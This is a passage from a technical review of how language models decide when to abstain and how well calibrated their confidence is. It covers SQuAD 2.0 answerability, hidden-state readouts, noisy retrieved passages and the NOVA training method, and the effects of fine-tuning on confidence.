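To remove easy cues, Rajpurkar and colleagues required each unanswerable question in SQuAD 2.0 to be relevant to its paragraph, which also had to contain a plausible wrong answer. In a sample of 100 questions labeled unanswerable, the most common specific methods were changing a name, number or date (21%) and using an antonym (20%). In one antonym example, the paragraph states that the extinction of the dinosaurs allowed rainforests to spread, and the question asks which extinction led to the decline of rainforests. Another 7% turned out to be answerable, so some labels are wrong.

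To measure the value of writing unanswerable questions by hand, they also generated some automatically, then trained and tested the same models on each kind. The best model's F1 was 89.6 on questions altered by word-swapping rules, 83.0 on questions paired with a different paragraph from the same article, and 67.6 on the handwritten questions. About half of the wrong answers to the handwritten questions exactly matched the plausible answer the crowdworker had marked.

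A third of SQuAD 2.0's training questions are unanswerable, and models learn from them when to abstain. Kamath and colleagues found that training on SQuAD 2.0 did not help selective prediction on unfamiliar datasets, but every passage in those datasets contained an answer.

Current language models still try to answer many unanswerable questions. *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) compares how strongly a model leans towards answering and towards abstaining at the end of the prompt. On average, the models leaned towards answering on 27% of unanswerable inputs, from 11% for a Qwen model to 41% for a small Gemma model.

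### An objective for unsupported answers

Lee, Han and colleagues (2023), in *When to Read Documents or QA History*, traced part of this overconfidence to the training loss. Their system retrieves text, and a language model, T5, writes the answer. The usual loss rewards a higher probability for the reference answer even when the retrieved text doesn't support that answer. During training, the model's token probabilities rose for both right and wrong answers, and the gap between the two shrank.

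Lee and colleagues trained the model to write "True" along with its answer if the retrieved text could answer the question, and "False" if it could not. The probability of "True" serves as a confidence score. Unlike entropy maximization, this method keeps confidence separate from the scores that select the answer.

The tests used two kinds of retrieved text: Wikipedia documents and machine-generated question-answer pairs. Each arrow in the table runs from the result with token probability to the result with the answerability score, and lower values are better in both columns.

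| Retrieved text and dataset | ECE | Area under the risk-coverage curve |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, Natural Questions | 0.305 → 0.154 | 0.290 → 0.307 |
| Documents, TriviaQA | 0.182 → 0.185 | 0.091 → 0.116 |
| Question-answer pairs, Natural Questions | 0.396 → 0.126 | 0.390 → 0.293 |
| Question-answer pairs, TriviaQA | 0.326 → 0.174 | 0.209 → 0.188 |

With documents, the answerability score halved the ECE on Natural Questions but ranked answers slightly worse than token probability did, probably because missing evidence caused few of the errors. By a simple string match, the documents contained the answer to 88.7% of the questions, but the smaller of two T5 models answered only 53.5% correctly. At least three quarters of its mistakes therefore occurred when the answer was present, and even a perfect judgement of answerability would have missed them. The question-answer pairs contained the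 answer to only 67.2% of the questions, so answerability could help more there.

In all four cases, the best ranking came from averaging three scores: token probability, answerability, and a prediction of how often sampled answers would be right.

### Reading answerability from a frozen model

Later methods leave the language model unchanged. They train a small classifier, called a readout, on its hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the prompt at a given layer. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) compared two readouts. One is logistic regression. The other subtracts the average hidden state of answerable examples from that of unanswerable ones and measures how far a new hidden state lies along the resulting direction.

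Logistic regression detected more unanswerable questions than the difference of means on the training dataset, but its detection rate fell by an average of 30.2% on other datasets, compared with 7.4% for the difference of means. Resetting the threshold for each new dataset further improved the difference-of-means method, which suggests that its direction transferred better than its threshold.

Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they added a small set of weights to Qwen2.5-7B and trained them to judge whether a question was answerable. The fine-tuned model was 91% accurate on the training dataset but 69% on others. A difference-of-means method scored 82.5% on the training dataset and 80% on the others, and asking the model whether the passage was sufficient scored 71%.

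### Real and empty passages as training examples

The simplest way to make an unanswerable training example is to delete the passage. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (October 2026), Zhang and colleagues tested whether later calibration can make up for training on such examples. One of their training questions is about the Western Bloc, but its passage describes the Eastern Bloc. They kept that passage for one readout and left it blank for the other.

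The experiment used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it and went as follows.

1. Give the frozen model a question and passage, and record its hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before it writes anything.
2. Fit a logistic readout to answerable questions and to unanswerable ones with their real passages.
3. Fit a second readout to the same questions and labels, but with the passages of the unanswerable questions removed.
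4. Calibrate both readouts on an identical set of labelled examples, all with real passages.
5. Test both on new texts, again with real passages.

If h is the standardized hidden state, the readout's score is s = w·h + b, and calibration turns it into a probability that the passage contains the answer:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αs + β)))

Training sets w and b, while calibration sets only α and β.

The SQuAD 2.0 test had 1,312 questions from 164 articles, and half of the questions were unanswerable. The other dataset, RepLiQA, consists of questions about fictional documents, so models can't have learned the answers in pre-training. Its test had 1,280 questions, 260 of them unanswerable. The Brier scores and AUROCs below are for answerability, not for whether the model's answer was right.

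| Dataset and model | Brier score, real passages | Brier score, empty passages | AUROC, real passages | AUROC, empty passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0, Qwen | 0.088 | 0.106 | 0.947 | 0.923 |
| SQuAD 2.0, Gemma | 0.099 | 0.121 | 0.934 | 0.904 |
| RepLiQA, Qwen | 0.028 | 0.047 | 0.996 | 0.984 |
| RepLiQA, Gemma | 0.042 | 0.064 | 0.992 | 0.978 |

Training on real passages was better in every row, and the confidence intervals for all four AUROC differences exclude zero. A readout trained with no real unanswerable passages before calibration still reached an AUROC above 0.9.

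Zhang and colleagues chose one layer per model for both readouts by testing on real passages, which may have helped the readout trained on empty passages. In preliminary tests with eight combinations of model and layer, readouts trained on empty passages had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on empty test passages, but between 0.534 and 0.924 on real ones. A developer with only empty examples would have seen near-perfect results at every layer and could easily have chosen a bad one. The main comparison may therefore understate how much worse a readout performs when the developer uses only empty passages both to train it and to choose the layer.

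Deleting a passage changes its content, its length and whether there is any text. The experiment can't separate the effects of these changes, so it doesn't establish that the better readout learned to detect a mismatch between question and passage.

### Why calibration cannot repair the ranking

As long as α is positive, a higher score always becomes a higher probability. Suppose a readout gives an unanswerable question a score of 2 and an answerable one a score of 1. Calibration can move both probabilities up or down, but the unanswerable question will still have the higher one, and any threshold that accepts the answerable question will accept both. (On SQuAD, the final probability is an average over six calibrated readouts, and no increasing rescaling of that average can change its order either.)

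AUROC depends on how often a readout puts an answerable-unanswerable pair in the wrong order. For Qwen on SQuAD 2.0, this happened with 5.3% of pairs when the readout was trained on real passages and 7.7% when it was trained on empty passages.

The Brier score can be split to show how much of the gap better calibration could close:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Uncertainty depends only on the mix of questions and is 0.250 when half are answerable. Miscalibration is the part of the score that the best order-preserving rescaling would remove. For Qwen, miscalibration was 0.006 with real passages and 0.008 with empty ones, while discrimination was 0.167 with real passages and 0.152 with empty ones. Even ideal recalibration on the test questions would therefore lower the second readout's Brier score only from 0.106 to 0.098, which is still worse than the first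 readout's 0.088.

The advantage does not hold for every kind of readout. Zhang and colleagues also combined each readout with the probability that the model would write the prescribed abstention. For difference-of-means readouts combined this way, training on empty passages gave a slightly lower (better) Brier score for Gemma on SQuAD 2.0, and a lower score in three of four comparisons on RepLiQA.

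### The effect on delivered answers

Zhang and colleagues tested whether better readouts improve the answers people receive by having each model answer all 11,873 questions in SQuAD 2.0's development set. Each model's answers stayed the same, except that the readout could replace an answer with an abstention. They chose the abstention thresholds to maximize F1 on 128 other answers per model.

| Policy | F1, Qwen | F1, Gemma |
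|---|---|---|
| No veto | 81.51 | 70.65 |
| Veto by readout trained on empty passages | 78.71 | 76.92 |
| Veto by readout trained on real passages | 82.70 | 78.85 |
| Veto by the probability of the abstention response | 81.67 | 78.12 |

Real passages raised F1 over empty ones by 3.99 points for Qwen and 1.93 for Gemma. The gain came from keeping more right answers, at the price of more answers to unanswerable questions:

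| Answers vetoed | Qwen, empty → real passages | Gemma, empty → real passages |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly right answers | 1,060 → 558 | 587 → 157 |
| Answers to unanswerable questions | 864 → 762 | 1,450 → 1,159 |

For Qwen, this means 502 more right answers and 102 more unsupported ones. F1 weights both kinds of error equally. At these thresholds, the exchange would stop being worthwhile if an unsupported answer did about five times as much harm as a lost right answer. For Gemma, which gained 430 right answers and 291 unsupported ones, the break-even ratio is only about 1.5. The harm from unsupported answers in a medical system could easily exceed that ratio, and the system would then need a stricter threshold.

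The comparison with no veto is less favourable. For Qwen, the veto trained on empty passages did worse than leaving the answers unchanged, so part of the 3.99-point gain comes from avoiding a harmful veto. The veto trained on real passages beat unchanged answers by 1.19 points, but the confidence interval (−0.24 to 2.62) includes zero. For Gemma, the veto trained on real passages clearly beat unchanged answers, by 8.20 points, but the interval for its 0.72-point lead over the veto based on the abstention response (−0.06 to 1.41) also includes zero. There is no clear evidence for either model that a readout is better than both leaving answers unchanged and using the abstention-based veto.

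### A shortcut in RepLiQA

The RepLiQA results provide little evidence about whether the readouts relate questions to passages. Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier on only the word counts of the question and the passage. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on answerable and unanswerable questions, was 95.3%. The readouts trained on real passages scored lower, at 91.6% for Qwen and 86.8% for Gemma. A classifier given only the question's words had an AUROC of 0.982.

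Training on empty passages harmed the word-count classifier too, raising its Brier score from 0.041 to 0.099. An advantage from training on real passages in this dataset may therefore not depend on the language model's hidden states. On SQuAD 2.0, similar text classifiers had a balanced accuracy of at most 54.3%, close to chance, so the differences there are better evidence about the hidden states.

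The same shortcut may explain why some models transfer poorly to other datasets. After Luo and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on RepLiQA, it classified questions in that dataset as answerable or unanswerable with 99.7% accuracy, but it scored only 69.4% on SQuAD 2.0.

### Answerability and correctness

A readout may judge a passage correctly and still be a poor indicator of whether the answer is correct. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a context as sufficient if it contains enough information to support a plausible answer, even a false one. Incomplete or contradictory passages are insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. It becomes sufficient if the text adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

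They labelled 115 difficult questions by hand, 63 as having sufficient context and 52 as lacking it. They tested models that were current in 2024. Each cell gives the percentages of right answers, abstentions and wrong answers.

| Model | Sufficient context | Insufficient context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84.1 / 1.6 / 14.3 | 9.6 / 50.0 / 40.4 |
| GPT-4o | 82.5 / 4.8 / 12.7 | 23.1 / 61.5 / 15.4 |
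| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.7 / 11.1 / 3.2 | 9.6 / 53.8 / 36.5 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71.4 / 3.2 / 25.4 | 9.6 / 55.8 / 34.6 |

A perfect detector of insufficient context would have stopped 21 of Gemini's wrong answers. It would also have stopped 5 right ones and let 9 wrong ones through.

On larger datasets the loss of right answers would be much greater. Joren and colleagues used Gemini to label whether each context was sufficient, and found that the strongest models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when it was not. Often the model knew the answer from training. Sometimes the question had only two possible answers, or the passage gave one of the facts needed and the model knew the rest.

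Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's own estimate that its answer was right, and had the model abstain when the combined score was low. Compared with using the model's estimate alone, this raised the share of answered questions that Gemini, GPT and Gemma got right by 2% to 10%. It made no difference for Gemma on one set of multi-step questions, where most of its answers were wrong anyway.

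Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, measured the two signals on the same questions. His unanswerable questions have no known answer or rest on a false premise, and a model's internal signal for these may differ from its signal for an uninformative passage, as *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) points out. For a small Gemma model, the average scores in standardized units were:

| Kind of question | Confidence in the answer | Answerability readout |
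|---|---|---|
| Answerable, model right | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answerable, model wrong | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Confidence separated right answers from the rest but hardly distinguished wrong answers from answers to unanswerable questions. The readout did the reverse. Its performance partly reflects how the dataset's questions were worded, since a classifier that saw only the questions reached an AUROC of 0.87. Wording was much less predictive on real Reddit questions, some of which had false premises. On those questions, readouts from five models had AUROCs of 0.69 to 0.73, compared with 0.50 to 0.58 for classifiers based on answer confidence.

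### Training on "I don't know"

Fine-tuning a model on examples of abstention can still make it abstain less often. Joren and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 2,000 HotpotQA questions with retrieved passages, and replaced the answers to 400 questions that had insufficient context with "I don't know". Abstentions fell from 9.2% to 2.0%, and wrong answers rose from 44.2% to 56.8%. Fine-tuning on the ordinary answers alone had eliminated abstentions, so the 400 examples had only a small effect.

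The training mixture may be the cause. About 56% of the questions in the set the researchers drew on had insufficient context, or roughly 1,100 of the 2,000. The model was therefore trained to answer without enough evidence on about 700 examples and to abstain on only 400. The researchers also selected the version of the model with the most right answers, a criterion that gives no credit for abstaining.

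## Misleading and irrelevant passages supplied by a search system

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search system looks for passages related to a question and puts them in a language model's prompt. The model then writes an answer using the passages, what it learned in training, or both. Some passages lack the answer, contradict it, or have nothing to do with the question.

Liu and colleagues studied how misleading and irrelevant passages affect the confidence that models state in words. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and two models of similar size trained on the outputs of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The questions came from Natural Questions, HotpotQA, StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require several reasoning steps) and Bamboogle (150 questions that combine two facts). Every model had an average ECE above 0.4 with passages from either of two standard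 search methods.

### Adding two noisy passages to a correct one

To find the cause, the researchers sorted passages into four types:

- A gold passage supports the correct answer.
- A counterfactual passage supports a wrong answer.
- A relevant passage shares the question's subject but doesn't contain enough to answer it.
- An irrelevant passage has nothing in common with the question.

One question asks which planet Kang, an alien in *The Simpsons*, comes from. The gold passage names Rigel VII. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the noisy passages, including two counterfactual ones that name Blargon-7 and Omicron Persei 8.

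In the controlled test, two of the models received either the gold passage alone or the gold passage with two noisy ones of a single type. These are averages over the four datasets and, for the mixed sets, over three positions of the gold passage:

| Passages | ECE, Llama | AUROC, Llama | ECE, DeepSeek-Llama | AUROC, DeepSeek-Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold only | 0.093 | 0.684 | 0.108 | 0.653 |
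| Gold and two relevant | 0.142 | 0.580 | 0.131 | 0.598 |
| Gold and two irrelevant | 0.163 | 0.549 | 0.121 | 0.606 |
| Gold and two counterfactual | 0.492 | 0.504 | 0.491 | 0.494 |

On Natural Questions and Bamboogle, average stated confidence rose when relevant or irrelevant passages were added to the gold passage. With counterfactual passages, confidence stayed about the same, so the large rise in expected calibration error (ECE) must come mainly from a fall in accuracy.

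*Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) reports that other models instead tended to be underconfident when they had one correct passage, although calibration again got worse when no passage was correct.

The counterfactual test is severe because the false passages outnumber the true one. If the three passages name three different planets, a reader with no other knowledge should give each answer about a one-in-three chance of being right. StrategyQA questions have only two possible answers, so both false passages support the same one. Agreement between passages is normally a good reason for confidence, but here the false passages share an error. Llama's AUROC on StrategyQA fell to between 0.29 and 0.40, which means it was usually more confident when it was wrong.

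### Three rules for confidence

Liu and colleagues propose three rules. Let f(q, P) be a model's answer and confidence for question q and passages P, and let ∅ stand for no passages.

1. Conflict independence: if passages contradict one another, the output should be close to f(q, ∅), the answer and confidence from memory.
2. Noise invariance: removing the irrelevant passages from P should not change f(q, P).
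3. Parametric fallback: if no passage helps, the output should again be close to f(q, ∅). ("Parametric" refers to the parameters in which the model stores what it learned.)

Entropy maximization has one target for every altered input, whereas these rules have different targets for different alterations. Suppose a model would be 60% confident from memory and 95% confident with the gold passage:

| Passages | Confidence under the rules | Confidence under entropy maximization |
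|---|---|---|
| Gold and two irrelevant | 95% | Near 0 |
| Gold and two contradictory | 60% | Near 0 |
| Three irrelevant | 60% | Near 0 |

The formal version of the first rule applies whenever a counterfactual passage is present, but the model's input doesn't label passages as counterfactual. The prompt therefore instructs the model to answer from memory only if several passages answer the question and disagree, which the model can check. If exactly one passage answers the question, or if several give the same answer, the model should use that answer.

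When every passage is false, the rules send a model back to memory only if the passages name different answers, so it still fully trusts a lone false passage or several that agree. Untrained Llama had an average ECE of 0.78 when given only counterfactual passages. The training sets with false passages always include the gold passage, so the models never train on sets in which every answer is false.

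### Whether memory is a good fallback

Liu and colleagues reason that a model often can't tell which of several conflicting passages is right, so it shouldn't base high confidence on any of them. They accept that one passage may be correct and that the model's memory may be out of date, but they aim for cautious confidence rather than the best possible answer.

The question about Kang shows a possible drawback of this. Before training, Llama answered "Omicron Persei 8" with 80% confidence. After training, it pointed out the contradiction, disregarded all three passages and answered "Xenon Prime" with 10% confidence. The lower confidence is much better calibrated, but the answer is still wrong and appears in none of the passages. Picking one of the three planets at random with 33% confidence would have been just as well calibrated and more useful.

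Answering from memory may often be no more accurate than picking at random. When a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy, so its accuracy can't exceed 1 minus the ECE. Without passages, the four models had ECEs of 0.64 to 0.81 on HotpotQA. If they were overconfident throughout, the model with the lowest ECE answered at most 36% of the questions correctly from memory, and the model with the highest answered at most 19%.

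Confidence from memory is also badly calibrated. Averaged over the four datasets, the models' ECE was 0.54 to 0.68 without passages and 0.42 to 0.55 with a search system and the same plain prompt. A model that strictly followed the first rule would therefore replace a poorly calibrated confidence with a worse-calibrated one. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that for obscure subjects, whether a model knew a fact explained only about 2% of the variation in its stated confidence. GPT-4o's confidence depended more on how famous the subject was than on whether the model knew the fact.

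A model may also be unable to ignore what it has just read. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) selected questions that a model could answer unaided, then supplied a context containing a false fact. Although the prompt allowed the models to use their own knowledge, Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly only 12.0% of the time and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B only 8.2%. In a larger system that first had the models write down what they knew, these figures rose to 32.2% and 67.0%. *Task Matters* (2025) also reports that contradictory passages lower performance even on tasks that require only the model's own knowledge. Conversely, a model's wrong belief can keep it from using correct evidence in another language, according to *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026).

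Pham and Tran have a more general objection to fixed rules. They score a right answer as +1, a wrong one as −1 and an abstention as 0. If a share π of contexts is right, a rule that ignores π has the average score

S(π) = π S(1) + (1 − π) S(0)

which is a straight line between its score on right contexts and its score on wrong ones. With the Qwen model, methods that follow the context scored about +0.70 at one end and −0.65 at the other. Memory alone was right on 43.4% of questions and wrong on 44.6%, for a score of about −0.01 whatever the context. With these figures, following the context is better when more than about 47% of contexts are right, and memory is better below that. A developer who doesn't know how reliable the search system is can't tell which to prefer.

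The amount of disagreement between a model's memory and the context it is given doesn't reliably show whether the memory is right. Llama's outputs with and without a false context diverged by 0.375 when its memory was right and by 0.367 when its memory was wrong.

Pham and Tran instead let the user state π. A small classifier estimates the probability P that each candidate answer is right, and the system adjusts this for answers that come from the context:

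logit P′ = logit P + logit π − logit π₀

where logit p is ln(p / (1 − p)) and π₀ is the share of right contexts in the classifier's training data, 0.25. An answer with a probability of 0.40 rises to 0.86 if the user sets π to 0.75. On the benchmark used for development, the ECE was 0.029 for Qwen and 0.054 for Llama when π was set correctly. The calibration did not carry over to a second benchmark, where average confidence was 0.49 in answers that were right 18% of the time.

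The two settings differ, since Pham and Tran study conflicts between a context and the model's memory, while Liu and colleagues' first rule concerns passages that contradict each other. But that rule also ignores source quality, so it has the same effect whether the passages come from an edited encyclopedia or an internet forum.

### Selecting about 2,000 examples

NOVA is the name of both the rules and the fine-tuning method based on them. The method trains models on their own responses, so it doesn't need a stronger model as a teacher, although Gemini wrote the noisy passages.

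For each HotpotQA training question, the researchers assembled three passages. Some sets combined the gold passage with at least one counterfactual passage, some combined it with relevant or irrelevant ones, and some had no gold passage. Each model wrote 16 responses per question. In each response it classified every passage, judged whether the set pointed to one answer, applied the rules, and gave an answer with a confidence. A series of filters then discarded most of the responses. For Llama, the numbers were:

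| Filter | Responses left |
|---|---|
| None | 96,000 |
| The answer, confidence and passage judgments are readable | 78,200 |
| The passage judgments are correct | 35,255 |
| The reasoning refers to the rules | 28,790 |
| Best Brier score for each question | 4,895 |
| The question survived for all four models | 2,801 |
| Equal numbers of the three kinds of passage set | 1,945 |

The filter that checks whether a response follows the rules searches for keywords such as "rules" and "Step 4", so a response can pass by mentioning a rule without applying it properly.

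The Brier filter keeps the response with the lowest score, so it can keep a wrong answer over a right one. For example, a right answer at 70% confidence scores 0.09, while a wrong one at 20% scores 0.04. The Brier score rewards honest confidence when averaged over many outcomes, but not when it is used to select the best response after the outcome is known. Suppose a model gives 16 answers at 100% confidence and eight are right. The calibrated confidence is 50%, but the filter keeps a right answer labelled 100%. Such questions would teach a model to be overconfident.

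Each model then trained on its own 1,945 selected responses for two passes, with changes only to a small set of added weights.

### What the reasoning adds to the labels

A model might simply learn from these examples to state lower numbers. As a control, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on the same questions, passages, answers and confidences but left out the reasoning. They also tested the rules as a prompt without any training. The table gives averages over four models and four datasets, with three passages per question:

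| Method | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, plain prompt | 0.405 | 0.662 |
| Untrained, rules in the prompt | 0.350 | 0.638 |
| Fine-tuned on answers and confidence labels | 0.406 | 0.646 |
| NOVA | 0.296 | 0.730 |

The paper's headline gain of 10.9% is an absolute fall in ECE from 0.405 to 0.296, or 27% in relative terms. The prompt alone achieved half of this fall but made the ranking of right and wrong answers slightly worse. Only the full method improved both ECE and the ranking.

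Training on labels alone had no effect on average because it helped two models and harmed the other two. It lowered the ECE from 0.411 to 0.353 for Llama and from 0.366 to 0.315 for Qwen, but raised it for both DeepSeek models, in one case from 0.437 to 0.517. The DeepSeek models normally reason at length before they answer, and the control trained them on examples without reasoning. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether NOVA's gain comes from judging passages or from preserving reasoning of any kind. A control with ordinary reasoning would have distinguished between these explanations.

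Another experiment grouped the test questions by which of the three rules applied to them and substituted NOVA's responses in one group at a time. Each substitution lowered the ECE. It fell most for Llama on questions where several passages appeared to answer the question, and for Qwen on questions where none did. NOVA therefore helped in all three situations, but the experiment doesn't show that each rule is necessary, because the substituted responses came from a model trained on all three rules.

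### More passages and a real search system

Liu and colleagues also report an out-of-distribution gain of 8.0%, which is again an absolute fall in ECE, from 0.277 to 0.198. They measured it on Natural Questions and Bamboogle with five passages per question instead of three. This is a weak test of robustness because the change made the task easier for the untrained models, whose ECE on the same two datasets had been 0.382 with three passages.

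Better evidence of transfer comes from the main results, because NOVA trained only on HotpotQA:

| Dataset | ECE, untrained | ECE, NOVA |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.452 | 0.336 |
| Natural Questions | 0.482 | 0.348 |
| StrategyQA | 0.405 | 0.306 |
| Bamboogle | 0.282 | 0.196 |

On average, the ECE fell nearly as much on the three unseen datasets as on HotpotQA.

The noisy passages in those tests were synthetic, like the ones in training. With real passages from the search system Contriever, the average ECE fell from 0.492 to 0.300. The paper reports this as a 39.0% reduction, which is relative, unlike the other two figures. The average AUROC rose from 0.631 to 0.708, so the models also got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The DeepSeek model based on Llama was an exception, becoming more cautious without improving in this way: its ECE fell by 0.143, but its AUROC hardly changed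 (0.684 to 0.685).

NOVA-trained models remain considerably miscalibrated. Their average ECE was above 0.25 in both the main test and the Contriever test, which is unsatisfactory by a standard that Liu and colleagues cite. Repeatedly sampling answers from a model without NOVA training, and using the share that agreed as its confidence, gave a slightly lower average ECE in the main test (0.279, compared with 0.296 for NOVA's stated confidence). But sampling takes more computation per question, and its AUROC was lower, at 0.673. Agreement among answers from NOVA-trained models had an ECE of 0.191, so the two methods can work together.

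### Accuracy after training

Average accuracy rose by 1.20 points for Qwen and by 1.67 and 1.15 points for the two DeepSeek models, but fell by about 5 points for Llama, contrary to the paper's statement that falling back on memory does not hurt accuracy. Llama's accuracy fell even though it had the largest improvement in calibration, with ECE dropping from 0.411 to 0.266.

These accuracies come from the main test, which includes noisy passages. They don't measure whether training reduced the models' accuracy when they receive only a correct passage, the closest equivalent here to clean data.

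All four models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models of 2026, and the questions have short answers. Liu and colleagues note that a single confidence score doesn't suit a long text in which some statements are right and others wrong. They also didn't test specialist fields such as medicine and law, where search errors may not fit their four types.

### Irrelevant text and a model's internal scores

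Irrelevant text made models state higher confidence, but it can lower the raw score they give the right answer. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, gave language models prompts such as "The capital of Germany is" and measured the raw score of the correct next word. Adding "Computers are useful" to the front of the prompt lowered the score of "Berlin" by 1.1, and adding a longer sentence about computers lowered it by 2.3. If the scores of all other words stayed the same, a fall of 1.1 would cut the odds of "Berlin" to a third. These prompts contained no gold passage and didn't ask the models to state their confidence, so the two findings are compatible.

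Kukreja and colleagues traced part of the effect to about ten attention heads per model, roughly 1% of the components that carry information between words. Stopping these heads from reading the added text recovered 57% of the lost accuracy on four tasks, and the models kept most of the benefit of useful passages.

In models that answer questions about images, the change in scores can be regular enough to reverse. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *When Irrelevant Text Matters*, asked yes-or-no questions with and without an unrelated Wikipedia sentence, which the prompt introduced as possibly related to the image. For each question they calculated the margin

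m = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

and found that the margin with the sentence, m_c, was close to a linear function of the margin without it, m₀:

m_c ≈ a·m₀ + b

For LLaVA-1.5-7B on POPE, a dataset of questions about whether an object is in a picture, a was 0.55 and b was −1.05. If "yes" and "no" are the only options, a "yes" at 95% falls to about 65%, while a "no" at 95% stays near 94%. The answer remains "yes" only if the original probability of "yes" is above about 87%. The direction of the shift depends on the wording of the options. When they were "true" and "false", the shift favoured "true".

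The correction inverts the line:

m_corrected = (m_c − b) / a

Dividing by a works like temperature scaling, but subtracting b can also change the answer. Fitting the two numbers requires a set of questions asked both with and without the sentence, but not the correct answers. Wang and colleagues tested the correction on other questions, again with LLaVA:

| Dataset | Accuracy, no added text | Accuracy, irrelevant text | Accuracy, corrected |
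|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 86.1% | 78.0% | 84.6% |
| AMBER | 82.7% | 74.9% | 79.7% |
| MME | 78.7% | 68.5% | 76.5% |
| GQA | 73.2% | 69.2% | 72.3% |

Values of a and b from POPE also worked on the other datasets, raising accuracy on MME from 68.5% to 76.6%. The linear pattern was much looser for the larger of two Qwen models, so the correction may not work as well for that model.

The correction is meant for irrelevant text, which limits its practical use, because anyone who knows that a text is irrelevant can remove it. Text that supported the right answer shifted the margins by different amounts (a = 0.63, b = −0.29), so the same correction would distort those margins. Wang and colleagues present the correction mainly as a test of whether the shift is systematic.

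The size of the problem is also uncertain. In the paper's main comparison, LLaVA's accuracy on POPE is 85.5% without the added sentence and 85.2% with it. The prompt appears to be the same, so these figures are hard to reconcile with the fall to 78.0%. The position of the irrelevant sentence also matters a great deal. When it came before the question instead of after, LLaVA's accuracy on POPE was 86.4% without any correction.

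## How fine-tuning changes a large language model's confidence

NOVA used fine-tuning to improve a model's confidence, but people usually fine-tune language models to get more right answers, which also changes the probabilities used as confidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that models trained to follow instructions are significantly worse calibrated than their base models, whatever chat format the prompt uses, and identifies post-training as the root cause. Post-training usually has several stages, so this comparison doesn't separate the effect of training on correct answers from that of the other stages.

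### Why probabilities move towards 0 and 1

The usual loss for one training example is −ln p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. Its slope with respect to that answer's raw score is p − 1, so every training step raises the score by an amount proportional to 1 − p. This increase shrinks as p grows but reaches zero only at p = 1. Conflicting examples can make p settle below 1, but if a large model memorizes each example, repeated passes through a small dataset keep widening the gaps between raw scores.

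If fine-tuning doubled every gap between answers' logits, then for a question with two possible answers, a confidence of 0.7 would become 0.84 and 0.9 would become 0.99. A threshold chosen before fine-tuning would then accept too many answers, but dividing the logits by a temperature of 2 would reverse the change exactly.

The damage is harder to repair if the gaps widen unevenly. For example, confidence in a right answer might rise from 0.80 to 0.82 after fine-tuning, while confidence in a wrong answer to another question rises from 0.70 to 0.95. If each question has two options, no temperature can restore the original order. Anyone using such a score has to check it again after fine-tuning and retrain any calibrator that was trained on the old model's probabilities.

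### A loss that stops at a margin

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2021), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, found confidences crowded near 0 and 1 in UnifiedQA, a version of the T5 language model that other researchers had fine-tuned on many question-answering datasets. They fine-tuned it further with a loss that compares the correct answer Y with each wrong candidate Y′:

Σ max(0, τ + s(Y′) − s(Y))

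Here s is the log probability of a candidate and τ is a fixed margin. Once the correct answer leads every other candidate by τ, the loss is zero, so it no longer pushes the model towards certainty.

On the multiple-choice datasets used for this training, accuracy rose from 72.7% to 73.7% and the ECE fell from 0.133 to 0.069. On other multiple-choice datasets, accuracy stayed at 76.9% and the ECE fell from 0.095 to 0.057. On extractive questions, the ECE barely changed and accuracy fell by one percentage point. The researchers included every candidate answer in the ECE, even those to which the model gave a probability near zero, so these values are probably lower than the ECE for the chosen answers alone.

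Jiang and colleagues then combined this training with temperature scaling, paraphrases of the candidates and extra text from Wikipedia. This lowered the ECE on the other multiple-choice datasets to 0.044 but also lowered accuracy by two points. The temperature fitted to the training datasets was 1.35, while 1.13 would have suited the new ones, so the scaling made the model underconfident on the new datasets. They did not test corrupted inputs.

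### Whether confidence still tracks quality

Flores, Spinoso di-Piano and Cheung (2026), in *Confident in a Confidence Score*, examined whether fine-tuning changes how well confidence ranks a model's outputs. They compared twelve scores:

- Six use probabilities. They are the average log probability of the output's tokens, their average entropy, the same entropy averaged over runs with dropout, and three summaries of the most probable outputs that a beam search finds.
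- Three measure how much the output varies between runs with dropout.
- Three multiply a probability-based score by a measure of agreement between outputs.

Researchers fine-tuned four models on English-to-Afrikaans translation, SQuAD question answering and GSM8K mathematics word problems. For each model and task, they calculated the Spearman correlation between confidence and output quality. The correlation is 1 if ranking the outputs by confidence gives the same order as ranking them by quality, and 0 if the orders are unrelated. They measured quality by F1 on SQuAD, exact match on GSM8K and overlap with a reference in translation.

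The paper's abstract says that correlation degrades after fine-tuning, but it improved in 96 of the 144 combinations of twelve scores, four models and three tasks, and got worse in the other 48. With three training runs per setting, only eight of the improvements and two of the declines were statistically significant.

The results for average token log probability show how much depends on the task. The table gives the change in its correlation with quality:

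| Model | Translation | SQuAD | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | +0.28 | +0.28 | +0.02 |
| Flan-T5-base | +0.26 | −0.07 | +0.01 |
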